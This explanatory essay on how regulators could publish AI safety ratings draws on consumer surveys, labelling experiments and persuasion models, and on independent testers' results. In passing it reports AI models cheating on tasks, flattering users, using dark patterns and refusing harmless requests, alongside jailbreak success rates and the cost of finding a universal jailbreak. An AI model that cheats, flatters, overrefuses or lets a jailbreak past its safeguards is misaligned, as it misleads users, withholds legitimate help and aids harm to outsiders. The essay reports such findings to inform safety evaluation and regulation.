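In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in how the provider handled conversations. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Safety wasn't one of the features, so the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for it.

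In the same survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how providers use their data, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. People who knew their assistant's training policy took more protective steps, and this difference was larger than the one associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that people mainly lack information, which would be encouraging for a regulator that publishes ratings. But people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

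*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring safety. It asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose 11 times between two AI systems for medical care, a bank loan or education. Each system's description listed four ethical principles, from a set of 11, that its designers had tried to follow. "Non-maleficence", which includes safety and security, ranked fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, but the differences were small. The estimates imply that 54% of people would choose a system offering non-maleficence over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity, the least popular principle. The figure is 56% for privacy, and about 57% for non-maleficence in the medical setting.

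A small group cared much more about safety than these averages suggest. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four types by their choices. The "safety conscious", 8% of the sample, would choose the safer system in that comparison about 89% of the time. Another 47% were "ethically disengaged" and showed hardly any preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group may rely on institutions to look after ethics, but people who clicked through the survey without much thought would produce nearly the same pattern. The descriptions also left out price and capability, so the study didn't measure what people would give up for safety.

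No comparable experiment on companies seems to exist.

### Whether people notice a label

American refrigerators can carry two energy labels, one detailed and one coarse. The mandatory yellow EnergyGuide label gives a model's yearly electricity use and estimated running cost. The Energy Star is a voluntary mark for efficient models. A model had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum to earn the star during most of the period studied in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018).

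Houde inferred what shoppers paid attention to from shifts in sales, using about 137,000 purchases from a large retailer between 2008 and 2011. Shoppers who work out running costs respond to local electricity prices, while those who rely on the Energy Star label respond when a model loses it. In 2008 the government tightened the label's requirement, and 674 of the retailer's 1,483 models lost it without changing in any other way.

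| Household income | Use running costs | Use the star | Use neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% |

The shares depend on Houde's assumption that there are exactly three types of shopper, but they suggest that many people ignore energy information even when they spend about $1,300 on an appliance with the label in front of them. A regulator that publishes AI ratings only on its own website should expect to reach a smaller share of people.

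Where a rating appears affects whether people act on it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added an alert for restaurants below the same low-score threshold, and intentions fell by another 9%. Careful readers learned almost nothing new from the alert, so some customers had probably overlooked the score or not known how to interpret it.

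People can also notice a label without acting on it. In a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Those who saw a label saying so rated the chatbot as less objective, but the label had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. A label that disclosed only that they were talking to an AI didn't change their opinion of it. Earlier studies disagree about whether labels work. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), one study found that AI certification labels had no effect, while research on online shops found that trust seals reassured customers.

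*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports a more favorable result. People bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. But that label eliminated a risk to the bidders themselves, whereas an "approved" band only makes harm less likely, and much of that harm may fall on people other than the user.

### What people think a score means

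San Francisco scores restaurants from 0 to 100 for hygiene, and nearly all get at least 71. In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) asked 1,149 Californians to guess how many restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation, with a bonus for accurate guesses. The table shows guesses from the participants who received no explanation of the scale.

| Hygiene score | Restaurants with a high-risk violation | Average guess |
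|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% |

People knew that higher scores were better, but they had little idea how much better. The real risk almost triples just below a score of 86, while the average guess of the risk rises by only about three percentage points. Their guesses also implied that 52% of restaurants score 86 or more, when 82% do, so a score of 86 looked more impressive than it was.

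Explaining the scale helped only a little. Kim and Martin showed some participants the share of restaurants in each of the city's four bands, and showed others both the shares and a description of each band. With the description, the average guess for scores of 81 to 85 rose from 22% to 25%, still far below 76%. Kim and Martin estimate that people with correct beliefs would have been willing to pay $2.87 less per meal on average. The two explanations closed $0.81 and $0.87 of that gap.

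So publishing exact scores doesn't guarantee that people will have exact beliefs, and this is probably a bigger problem for an index than for a plain rate. A reader can understand that an agent cheats in 8% of runs, but a safety score of 81 means little to someone who doesn't know which harms models with that score tend to cause. Bands need explaining too. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a user study of AI labels that resembled energy and nutrition labels, found that people valued the labels' accessibility but that the technical content and the measures behind the grades needed to be clearer.

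### An experiment with bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (January 2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested whether people use quality labels well when choosing an AI system. The experiment builds on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers then pay only for average quality, which can drive out sellers of good products.

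The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants learned at once whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons were right 15% of the time. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

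Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants knew that the number stayed the same, but not what it was. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy on a benchmark, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons. With full disclosure, they saw the quality of the training data too, which revealed every lemon. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, in a group of 30 people. The other six groups had 50 people each.

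The partial label works much like an "approved" band, because the systems with high benchmark accuracy include some lemons as well as good systems. The table shows how many more coins people earned with each kind of disclosure than with none. People could earn at most 300 coins per task.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Good systems among those with high benchmark accuracy | Extra coins per task, partial disclosure | Extra coins per task, full disclosure |
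|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 36 | not tested |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 24 | not tested |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 8 (not significant) | 91 |

Partial disclosure helped people pick better systems, but it didn't significantly change how often they delegated. Across both conditions, participants delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. With nine lemons, they would have done better to delegate nothing, since a random pick among the systems with high benchmark accuracy would have been right only 34% of the time, compared with an expected 55% for people on their own.

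Full disclosure clearly did better than partial disclosure in the only market where Erlei and colleagues tested both. Even with full disclosure, people delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could see which system was good. This cost them 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could expect from delegating everything. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or distrust of AI might explain it, but the experiment can't tell which. Erlei and colleagues recommend simple, partial disclosure over exhaustive detail, partly because full disclosure is hard to achieve, but their results don't show that people do better with less information.

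The "below standard" band deters people only if they know roughly how many unsafe models it contains, and the experiment also suggests they may not. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and their estimates hardly improved with practice. A regulator that uses bands should therefore publish, at least roughly, how many models of each kind a band contains, which wouldn't identify individual models.

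Accuracy is only part of what a safety rating measures. For the clinic that wants a model to answer patients' questions, a wrong answer is a safety problem, and the experiment is a reasonable guide. It is a much weaker guide for a model that helps fraudsters or occasionally deletes a customer's files. Participants saw every mistake immediately and bore the loss themselves, whereas many safety failures are rare, hard to notice or harmful mainly to others. Erlei and colleagues say that people might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure. The full label was also very easy to read, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with a long table of test results. Participants also had to pass a quiz on the instructions, so it doesn't show how many users would notice or understand a rating in ordinary life.

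### What happened to the restaurant grades

Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had become more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. The fall in admissions became a standard argument for simple grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the debates the paper identified about adopting such grades elsewhere.

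Ho and colleagues could reproduce the 20% figure from the original five years of data, but not from data covering 1983 to 2009. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions were already falling. The original method also produced an "effect" of about the same size in Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues corrected the comparison, the effect disappeared.

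Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison is more convincing because the outbreak was concentrated in the south, so the 20% figure isn't good evidence for public ratings.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may have changed behavior without a measurable effect on health. The grades may also be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems in how grading worked. An AI regulator should track incidents as well as sales, because a shift toward highly rated models doesn't prove that anyone is safer.

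### Two mistakes that bands invite

One mistake is to forget that the models in a band differ. A deployer that thinks all approved models are the same will see no reason to pay for further tests. The three approved models from the beginning help with 1%, 2% and 4% of harmful requests. A deployer that expects 10,000 such requests and picks one of these models at random should expect about 233 failures. With the best model, it should expect 100, so it should be willing to pay for tests that identify that model and prevent about 133 failures on average.

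The mistake is worse when people choose within a band by price. If the cheapest approved model is the one that fails 4% of the time, a deployer that always picks the cheapest gets 400 failures instead of 233. Users who know this should expect a cheap approved model to be less safe than the average approved model, at least where safety work raises prices.

The other mistake is to overreact to a cutoff. Two models that fail 4.9% and 5.1% of the time are practically the same, but a 5% cutoff gives them different labels. A user who sees only the labels is right to treat the models differently, but overreacts if they respond more strongly than the difference between the two bands' averages justifies.

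Houde estimates that shoppers who relied on the Energy Star label would pay an extra $163 to $430 for it, depending on income, on top of the value of the electricity that certified models save on average. Some may have liked buying something green, while others may have taken the star as a sign of general quality. Manufacturers responded by making many models that only just qualified. More bands don't necessarily lead buyers to pay attention to finer differences. Houde mentions a study of cars graded from A to G in which only the A grade raised prices, so buyers may have treated the seven grades as two.

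Yelp's alert made people react more strongly to the same low scores, but it may have corrected an underreaction, because Kim and Martin's participants had badly underestimated the risk behind most low scores. Whether a sharp label misleads people depends partly on what they would have believed without it.

### When the cost of reading favors bands

The earlier argument that a regulator with the same aims as its users should rate each model assumed that reading the ratings takes no effort. If it does take effort, bands can help even when the regulator isn't trying to influence users' choices.

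In an invented example, each user is deciding whether to adopt one model, which is equally likely to have a safety score of 20, 40, 60 or 80. A third of users have a minimum score of 30, a third 50 and a third 70. As before, users who adopt the model gain its score minus their minimum. One band covers scores of 20 and 40, and the other covers 60 and 80. Anyone can understand a band at a glance, but understanding an exact score takes time and effort, which the example measures in the same points as the gain.

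| What the regulator publishes | Average gain if reading a score costs 1 | Average gain if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores only | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Bands only | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Both | 11.3 | 10.3 |

When only exact scores are available and reading them takes effort equivalent to 4 points, most users don't read them. Users whose minimum acceptable score is 30 adopt without looking, and those whose minimum is 70 decline without looking. Bands don't help these users, but they lead the middle group to the right choice without the effort of reading exact scores. Bands alone do better than scores alone once that effort exceeds about 1.7 points.

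Publishing both the band and the score is best because users can see from the band whether they need to read the score. A user who requires a score of at least 30 can adopt any model in the upper band and needs to check scores only in the lower one. So users' inattention is a good reason to put a band on the label, but usually not a reason to hide the score.

The example assumes that people interpret the band correctly, and Houde's work shows what can happen if they don't. The star led some shoppers to stop working out running costs. In his simulation, the star left shoppers about $5 to $12 worse off per purchase, but only $1 to $3 when he removed the extra amount that people would pay for the star itself.

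These losses are small, and Houde's calculation leaves out the main benefit of a simple label, which is that it saves shoppers the effort of working out running costs. For many people that could be worth more than a few dollars. He also holds products and prices fixed and leaves out any environmental benefit. His results are a good reason to worry about misleading labels, but they don't show that shoppers would be better off without a star.

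Users' inattention can justify withholding scores only if seeing the scores makes people worse at using the band. For instance, a crowded label might put them off, or they might misread the score and trust their misreading. A regulator could test this before it decides by showing some people only the band and others both the band and the score. It could also leave the score off the label and put it one click away. Where other people bear much of the harm, a user may sensibly save effort and still read less than would be best for society.

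### Individuals, purchasing teams and software

The effort of reading ratings matters most for individuals. A person with a $20 subscription won't study five benchmarks, so a band in the app or at the point of sale may be the only rating they use. For some products, though, an organization chooses. Zou found that 79% of ChatGPT's paying users paid for it themselves, while 72% of those with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot got it through an employer or school.

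A purchasing team can spread the effort of reading ratings over many users. If it buys for 100 people with the same minimum score, a reading effort of 4 points comes to only 0.04 points per person, so the team should read the exact scores. But it may still write "approved models only" into its policy because that rule is easy to check and defend. Under that rule, the team accepts a model just above the cutoff and rejects one just below it, even if everyone on the team knows that the two are nearly identical. How often this happens with AI models is unknown. A regulator could reduce the damage by giving teams a sample clause that sets a required score for the risk they care about.

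Some companies use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models, often to save money. A router can read thousands of exact scores with very little computation, so inattention isn't a reason to give it bands instead. But it follows whatever rule its owner sets. If the rule is "use the cheapest approved model", the router would send every request to the cheapest model in the approved band, even if that model is also the least safe. Exact scores in a machine-readable format would let the owner set a stricter safety limit for medical questions than for restaurant recommendations.

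Software that uses a language model to choose may be less predictable. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how 17 language models chose between pairs of consumer products in more than 80,000 trials. Prices, ratings and nudges influenced the models more than they influenced a comparison group of 30 people. The products weren't AI models and the language models are now old, but an agent that reads every score may still give too much weight to a label. A company that lets an agent choose its models could check for this by removing the label, keeping the scores the same, and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

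## Users with other information or different needs

A user who understands every rating can still make a band ineffective by learning more than the regulator meant to disclose. The simplest persuasion model has one user, who knows only what the regulator publishes. Real users can look at other tests, and they want different things from an AI model.

### When users can test models themselves

In the earlier example, the market has three equally common types of model, and adopting them is worth −4, +1 and +2 to a user and −10, −1 and +2 to society. If the regulator pools unsafe and middling models in a "below standard" band, users decline every model in the band and society gets 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 under individual ratings.

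Now give users a test that tells unsafe models from middling ones with accuracy a. A middling model passes with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. The band holds equal numbers of both, so a model that passes is middling with probability a, and adopting it is worth this much to a user:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−4) = 5a − 4

The result is negative if a is below 0.8. A user whose test is right 79% of the time therefore ignores it and declines the whole band, as the regulator intended. From 0.8 up, users adopt the models that pass (at exactly 0.8 they are indifferent, and the example assumes that they adopt). They now use all the safe models, a share a of the middling ones and a share 1 − a of the unsafe ones, so society's average is

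[2 − a − 10(1 − a)] / 3 = 3a − 8/3

This is 3(1 − a) less than society gets when the regulator rates each model.

| Accuracy of users' test | What users adopt from the band | Users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | Models that pass | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| 0.9 | Models that pass | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | Models that pass | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 1 | All middling models | 1.00 | 0.33 |

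Pooling is safe only while outside information is too weak to act on. At 0.8, a tiny improvement in the test moves society from the best outcome in the table to the worst, without benefiting users. Even a perfect test only returns society to 1/3, the same as under individual ratings.

Weak tests can also change users' choices when combined. Suppose two independent testers are each right 70% of the time. Neither result alone would change anyone's choice, but a model that passes both tests is middling with a probability of about 84%, so users adopt it and society's average falls to 0.20.

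A regulator that knows how accurate the outside tests are can respond by putting fewer middling models in the band. With u unsafe models, m middling models and test accuracy a, the band still deters users as long as m × a is less than 4u × (1 − a). If there are ten models of each type and a is 0.9, the band can hold up to four middling models alongside the ten unsafe ones. Users then adopt the other six middling models and the safe ones, and society's total is 14, compared with 1 under the old band and 10 under individual ratings. At an accuracy of 0.95 the band can hold only two middling models, and above about 0.976 it can hold none.

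The "approved" band for overcautious users fails less badly. In that example, a middling model is worth −1 to a user and +1 to society, while a safe model is worth +2 to both. Once users can tell the two apart with accuracy above 2/3, they reject approved models that fail their test. Society's average then drops from 1 to (1 + a)/3, which is (1 − a)/3 below what individual ratings would give. That shortfall is a ninth of the one in the first example, because a wrong test result now makes someone miss a good model rather than adopt an unsafe one.

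### How a regulator should respond to outside information

Better outside information can also change what the regulator chooses to publish. In Kolotilin (2018), *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach*, a school grades a student to get them hired, and the employer also interviews the student. The student is good with probability 0.2, and the employer hires if its estimate of that probability reaches 0.5. If the interview is right less than about 71% of the time, the school does best to give good grades so rarely that they convince even an employer whose interview went badly. Above that accuracy, it does best to give good grades more often, although they then convince only an employer whose interview went well. These grades reveal less, so a better interview can leave the employer worse off. If a good hire is worth 1 to the employer and a bad one −1, the employer's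 expected gain falls from about 0.11 at 70% accuracy to zero at 72%.

If independent tests improved, a regulator that only wanted more adoption might also approve models more freely. In the three-type example, a regulator that worries about external harm should instead become stricter and move middling models out of the band.

Both responses require the regulator to know what users know. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a designer without this knowledge. The designer first keeps only the rules that give the best possible guarantee against whatever else users may learn, then picks the one that works best if its guess about users' information is right.

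They derive a simple check for whether two types may share a rating. The designer must separate them if, for at least one mix of the two, it does better by telling users which is which than by leaving them uncertain. One such mix is one unsafe model to nine middling ones. Users who can't tell them apart adopt all ten, and society gets −1.9 per model. If users could tell, they would adopt only the nine middling ones, and society would get −0.9 per model. The "below standard" band therefore fails the check. The "approved" band also fails, because users who think an approved model is probably middling would reject the safe ones too.

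This approach doesn't always lead to full disclosure. In a variant of the prosecutor example, a defendant may be innocent, guilty of a misdemeanor or guilty of a felony. Dworczak and Pavan find that the prosecutor should always reveal innocence but doesn't have to distinguish the two kinds of guilt. A hostile witness could then leave the prosecutor no worse off than full disclosure would have.

The standard is strict because it prepares the regulator for an outside source of information that wants the regulator's policy to fail. Independent testers have no such aim, but developers of middling models come fairly close, because each would win customers by proving that its model isn't one of the unsafe ones in the band. If they could all prove it, users would adopt every middling model, the same outcome as if the regulator had rated each one.

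### What independent testers already publish

Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. By early December 2026, its tracker had reports on 78 models. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 evaluation results, including how often a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons (1.4%) and biological weapons (2.9%). Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

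Such a test reaches an accuracy of 0.8 only if the models differ enough. Suppose a middling model cheats in 4.1% of runs and an unsafe one in 8.0%. A test with 125 independent runs, the minimum that Gray Swan's published design implies, would sort them correctly about 80% of the time, which is the accuracy at which the band collapses. If the rates were 19.5% and 44.1%, it would sort them correctly more than 99% of the time. A deployer whose instructions differ from the tester's would learn less from it.

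Coverage is also uneven. Gray Swan has results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models but on cheating for only 20. A regulator may still know things nobody else does, for instance from tests that rely on classified information. A band based on such a test could keep a model's exact result hidden for some time. For models on the tracker, however, people could already easily learn more than a band based on cheating rates would show.

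Many users won't consult outside tests, which helps the regulator. In the three-type example, suppose some users rely on an outside test and the rest see only the band. Pooling is still better for society than rating each model if fewer than 36% of users rely on a test with 0.8 accuracy, or fewer than 53% on one with 0.9 accuracy. These should be shares of usage rather than of customers, because one large deployer may account for as much use as a million individuals.

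The "below standard" band works best on organizations that refuse every model in it, but these organizations are also the users best able to buy or run their own tests. Individuals are less likely to read a tracker, but the band can still be harmful because they respond to it more gradually. The best remaining audience is probably an organization with a written rule that allows only approved models and staff who have no reason to question it.

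### Users who start from different beliefs

Users can also differ in what they believe before they see any rating. If a user believes that a share p of the models in the band is unsafe, they adopt a model that passes their test when the test's accuracy, a, satisfies a/(1 − a) > 4p/(1 − p). A user who believes that 80% are unsafe therefore needs an accuracy above 0.94, while one who believes that only a third are unsafe needs an accuracy above 0.67. A regulator that publishes how many unsafe models the band contains would bring users' beliefs closer together, but would sometimes lose the extra deterrence that came from exaggerated fears.

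In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) show that a designer can exploit such disagreement. A politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project whose value may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 and so initially expects 1.7. If they agreed on the probabilities, no study could raise expected effort. Because they disagree, the politician gains from a study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. The bureaucrat will then expect 1.5 if it is and about 1.83 if it isn't. Under his own probabilities, these figures still average 1.7, but the politician sees a 90% chance of the higher one and so expects an average of 1.8.

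Alonso and Câmara find that when there are three or more possible values, a designer can gain in this way for almost any pair of beliefs. A safety regulator should be reluctant to copy the politician. His study gives the best and worst projects the same result, and it raises effort only because the bureaucrat holds beliefs that the politician thinks are wrong.

### One public rating for users with different thresholds

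Users who agree about how safe a model is may still need different levels of safety. The regulator might ask each user for their minimum score and send back a rating tailored to the answer. Users would give whichever answer got them the most useful rating.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that one public rating can sometimes achieve everything that tailored ratings can. The result holds if users only decide whether to adopt a model, their gain rises linearly with its safety, and the regulator cares about a weighted sum of adoption and users' gains.

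The 2016 version of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* gives the full proof, which plots each user's expected gain against their minimum score. Full disclosure gives the highest possible curve and no disclosure the lowest. Because users pick the answer that suits them best, any tailored scheme produces a curve that lies between these two and never bends downward. For every such curve, there is also a public rating that produces it. The slope of the curve shows how many users adopt, so the regulator does equally well with the public rating.

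Differences between users also protect them. The prosecutor could leave the judge with no gain because he knew exactly how much evidence would convince her. When users have different thresholds that the regulator can't observe, a band that is barely enough to convince a demanding user still clearly benefits a less demanding one.

An earlier version of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, 2015) considers a government deciding how much to tell people about the value of cigarettes, including the health risks, when every sale does the same harm to others. If eager buyers are more common than reluctant ones all along the scale, the government should disclose everything, however large the external harm. If people's thresholds for buying cluster around one level, it should generally pool all quality levels below a cutoff and reveal exact quality above it.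 A higher price or greater external harm can only enlarge the pool. At a high price, few people would buy without information, so information is more likely to create new smokers than to deter existing ones.

This suggests that a regulator should publish more detail about models that most people would use anyway, such as free chatbots, and that a "below standard" band suits products that most people hesitate to adopt. But AI models also differ in how much they harm people who don't use them. If safer models do less of this harm, the case for disclosure is stronger than it is for cigarettes, because exact scores also move people toward the less harmful products.

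### How one cutoff can help one group and fail another

Suppose the hospitals in a market value the three types of model at −4, +1 and +2, as before. Small firms have worse alternatives, so they value each type 2 higher, at −2, +3 and +4. Each type does the same harm to outsiders whichever group adopts it, so the three types are worth −8, +1 and +4 to society when small firms adopt them.

| Rule | Hospitals adopt | Small firms adopt | Society's average from hospitals | Society's average from small firms |
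|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each model | Middling, safe | Middling, safe | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Pool unsafe with middling | Safe | All three | 0.67 | −1.00 |

The band helps hospitals choose well, but an average model from it is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = +0.5 to a small firm, so small firms adopt every model, including the unsafe ones. Pooling is better for society only if small firms account for less than a ninth of use.

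Society would do best if the regulator showed hospitals only the band and small firms the exact ratings. But hospitals would want the exact ratings too, since these would raise their own average gain from 2/3 to 1. If the regulator relied on users to say which group they belonged to, hospitals would therefore claim to be small firms.

Many deployers also have more than two options. A bank might use no model, use one whose work its staff check, or let one work unattended. Kolotilin and colleagues' *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017) shows that tailored ratings can then do better than any public one. In its example, each user chooses one of two scales with different cutoffs and sees only the rating on that scale. If the regulator published the ratings on both scales, users could combine them and learn more than either was meant to reveal.

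### When safety has several dimensions

A model that resists misuse may still cheat on its tasks or refuse harmless requests. In this invented example, three models have the same average score.

| Model | Resists misuse | Completes tasks honestly | Answers harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

A public library that offers a model to anonymous visitors may care mostly about misuse. A logistics firm that leaves agents to work overnight needs them to work honestly, and a toxicologist needs a model that doesn't refuse ordinary questions about poisons. The overall rating puts all three models in one band, and publishing the exact average wouldn't help. Each user would have to pick at random, with an expected score of 70 on the dimension they care about. If the regulator instead gave a pass or fail on each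 dimension with a cutoff of 75, A would pass only the first, B only the second and C only the third. Each user would then find the best model for their needs, with scores of 90, 90 and 80 respectively.

A composite loses less information if models that do well on one hazard also do well on the others. Three recent models on Gray Swan's tracker rank in the same order on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating: GPT-6.2 Astra first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third. A composite of these three results would therefore rank them correctly for almost anyone. But the pattern doesn't extend to prompt injection, so a regulator should check how closely results correlate across hazards before combining them.

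Separate bands for each hazard solve this problem but soon produce too many combinations. The tracker sorts its results into nine risk areas. Nine pass-or-fail bands allow 512 profiles, so in a market of 78 models, many could have a profile of their own. Users would have to read nine labels for each model, and the bands would often identify individual models when the regulator meant to group them.

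Rating models by use is a compromise. A label such as "suitable for children" could require a minimum result on each hazard that matters for that use, so a strong result on one couldn't make up for a bad result on another. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gray Swan reports rates of 17.0% for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) and 30.7% for dark patterns (ways of manipulating users). Both matter a great deal in a child's AI companion, but an average that weighted weapons safeguards heavily enough could hide them. Parents would need only one label, and the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a child.

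General-purpose models have more uses than any regulator could list. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that deployers should do much of the testing because they are closer to the people affected. The paper is about fairness, but its argument also applies to safety. A children's app may add its own filters, so a rating of the model alone can't show whether the app is suitable. The regulator could rate a few common uses and publish results by hazard for everyone else. It should also say that a missing label doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since a model that suits a nurse may well be too frank for a child.

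Ratings by use work well when users care about different hazards. But they don't resolve the conflict between hospitals and small firms, because hospitals could read the small firms' label.

The 2015 version of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* contains a similar case, in which a product has each of two qualities with probability one half. One user adopts only if sure of the first quality, and another only if sure of the second. A third adopts unless the product is likely to have both, perhaps because a model with both refuses too much. If each of the first two users privately learns only about the quality they care about, the average adoption rate is two thirds. If everyone learns about both qualities, the average falls to 58%. No public rating can raise it to two thirds.

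### A public band with details for qualified deployers

The regulator could publish a band and give the full results only to deployers that meet certain conditions. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) studies arrangements like this, which are neither fully public nor fully private, including cases where one group sees everything another group sees and more.

The idea has some support among AI risk experts, though for a different reason. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts about models that estimate the risk of AI-enabled attacks and other catastrophes. Participants favored sharing the general findings widely but sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. They worried mainly that attackers could use the details, whereas a regulator that pools AI models wants to influence ordinary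 users.

Giving the full results only to some deployers can be better than showing everyone a band or showing everyone the full results, if the regulator chooses the right deployers. In the three-type example, suppose half of all use comes from deployers whose safeguards remove the external harm of a middling model. With the full results, they adopt middling and safe models, and society gets (1 + 2)/3 = 1 on average from their use. Everyone else sees only the band, and society gets 2/3 from their use. The overall average is 5/6, compared with 2/3 if everyone sees only the band or everyone sees the full results. The regulator should choose deployers based on what they do about external harm. If it chose deployers that were large or technically skilled but lacked such safeguards, the full results would lead them to adopt harmful middling models, and society would get only 1/3 from their use.

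This advantage lasts only as long as the details stay private. If 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of leaking a model's results in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one deployer leaks them that year is 63%.

Leaks do even more damage when a sender tells different people different things. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example in which a seller privately recommends a product to three buyers. The seller recommends a good product to all three. It also recommends a bad product to the least cautious buyer every time, to the second buyer half the time, and to the most cautious buyer almost never. This earns the seller an average of about 0.9 when the product is bad. But if the most cautious buyer shows the others that she got no recommendation, they know the product is bad, and the seller's average falls to about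 0.002.

The seller can protect itself by sometimes withholding recommendations for good products too, so that buyers can't conclude from a missing recommendation that a product is bad. Its average for a bad product is then about 0.22 even if one buyer's message leaks. In some cases, the number of leaks needed to eliminate the entire advantage of private messages grows only logarithmically with the number of receivers. These are worst-case results, and Haghtalab and colleagues find much smaller losses for several kinds of random leak. Unlike the seller, a safety regulator could hardly protect its other messages this way, because it would have to issue false warnings about good models.

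People might also work out the details without any leak. If a well-known hospital group with access to the full results adopts a "below standard" model, everyone else can infer that the model is middling rather than unsafe. Users without the hospital group's safeguards would then adopt it too. In the example, if they could identify every middling model this way, society's average would fall from 5/6 to 2/3, the same as with full disclosure. The regulator could require qualified deployers to keep their choice of model secret, but their customers would then be unable to check which model they were relying on.

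Restricted access therefore works better for details that other people can't infer from which model a deployer buys, such as the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards. A qualified deployer can use these prompts to test its own filters.

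## Misuse, crowding and relaxed precautions

A precise public ranking of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, helps customers avoid poorly protected models, but it also helps criminals find the weakest one. Ratings also affect how many deployers depend on the same model and how carefully they check its work.

### What a ranking is worth to an attacker

If the regulator puts the models with the weakest safeguards in one band, attackers have to find out for themselves which model's safeguards are easiest to get past. Most ordinary users lose little. An accountant, for example, doesn't need to know which of five poorly protected models is worst at refusing questions about weapons. The harm from misuse falls mainly on outsiders, which is the usual reason for a regulator to pool models in one band.

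Results from the research nonprofit FAR.AI give a rough idea of how much a band would hide. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

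| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
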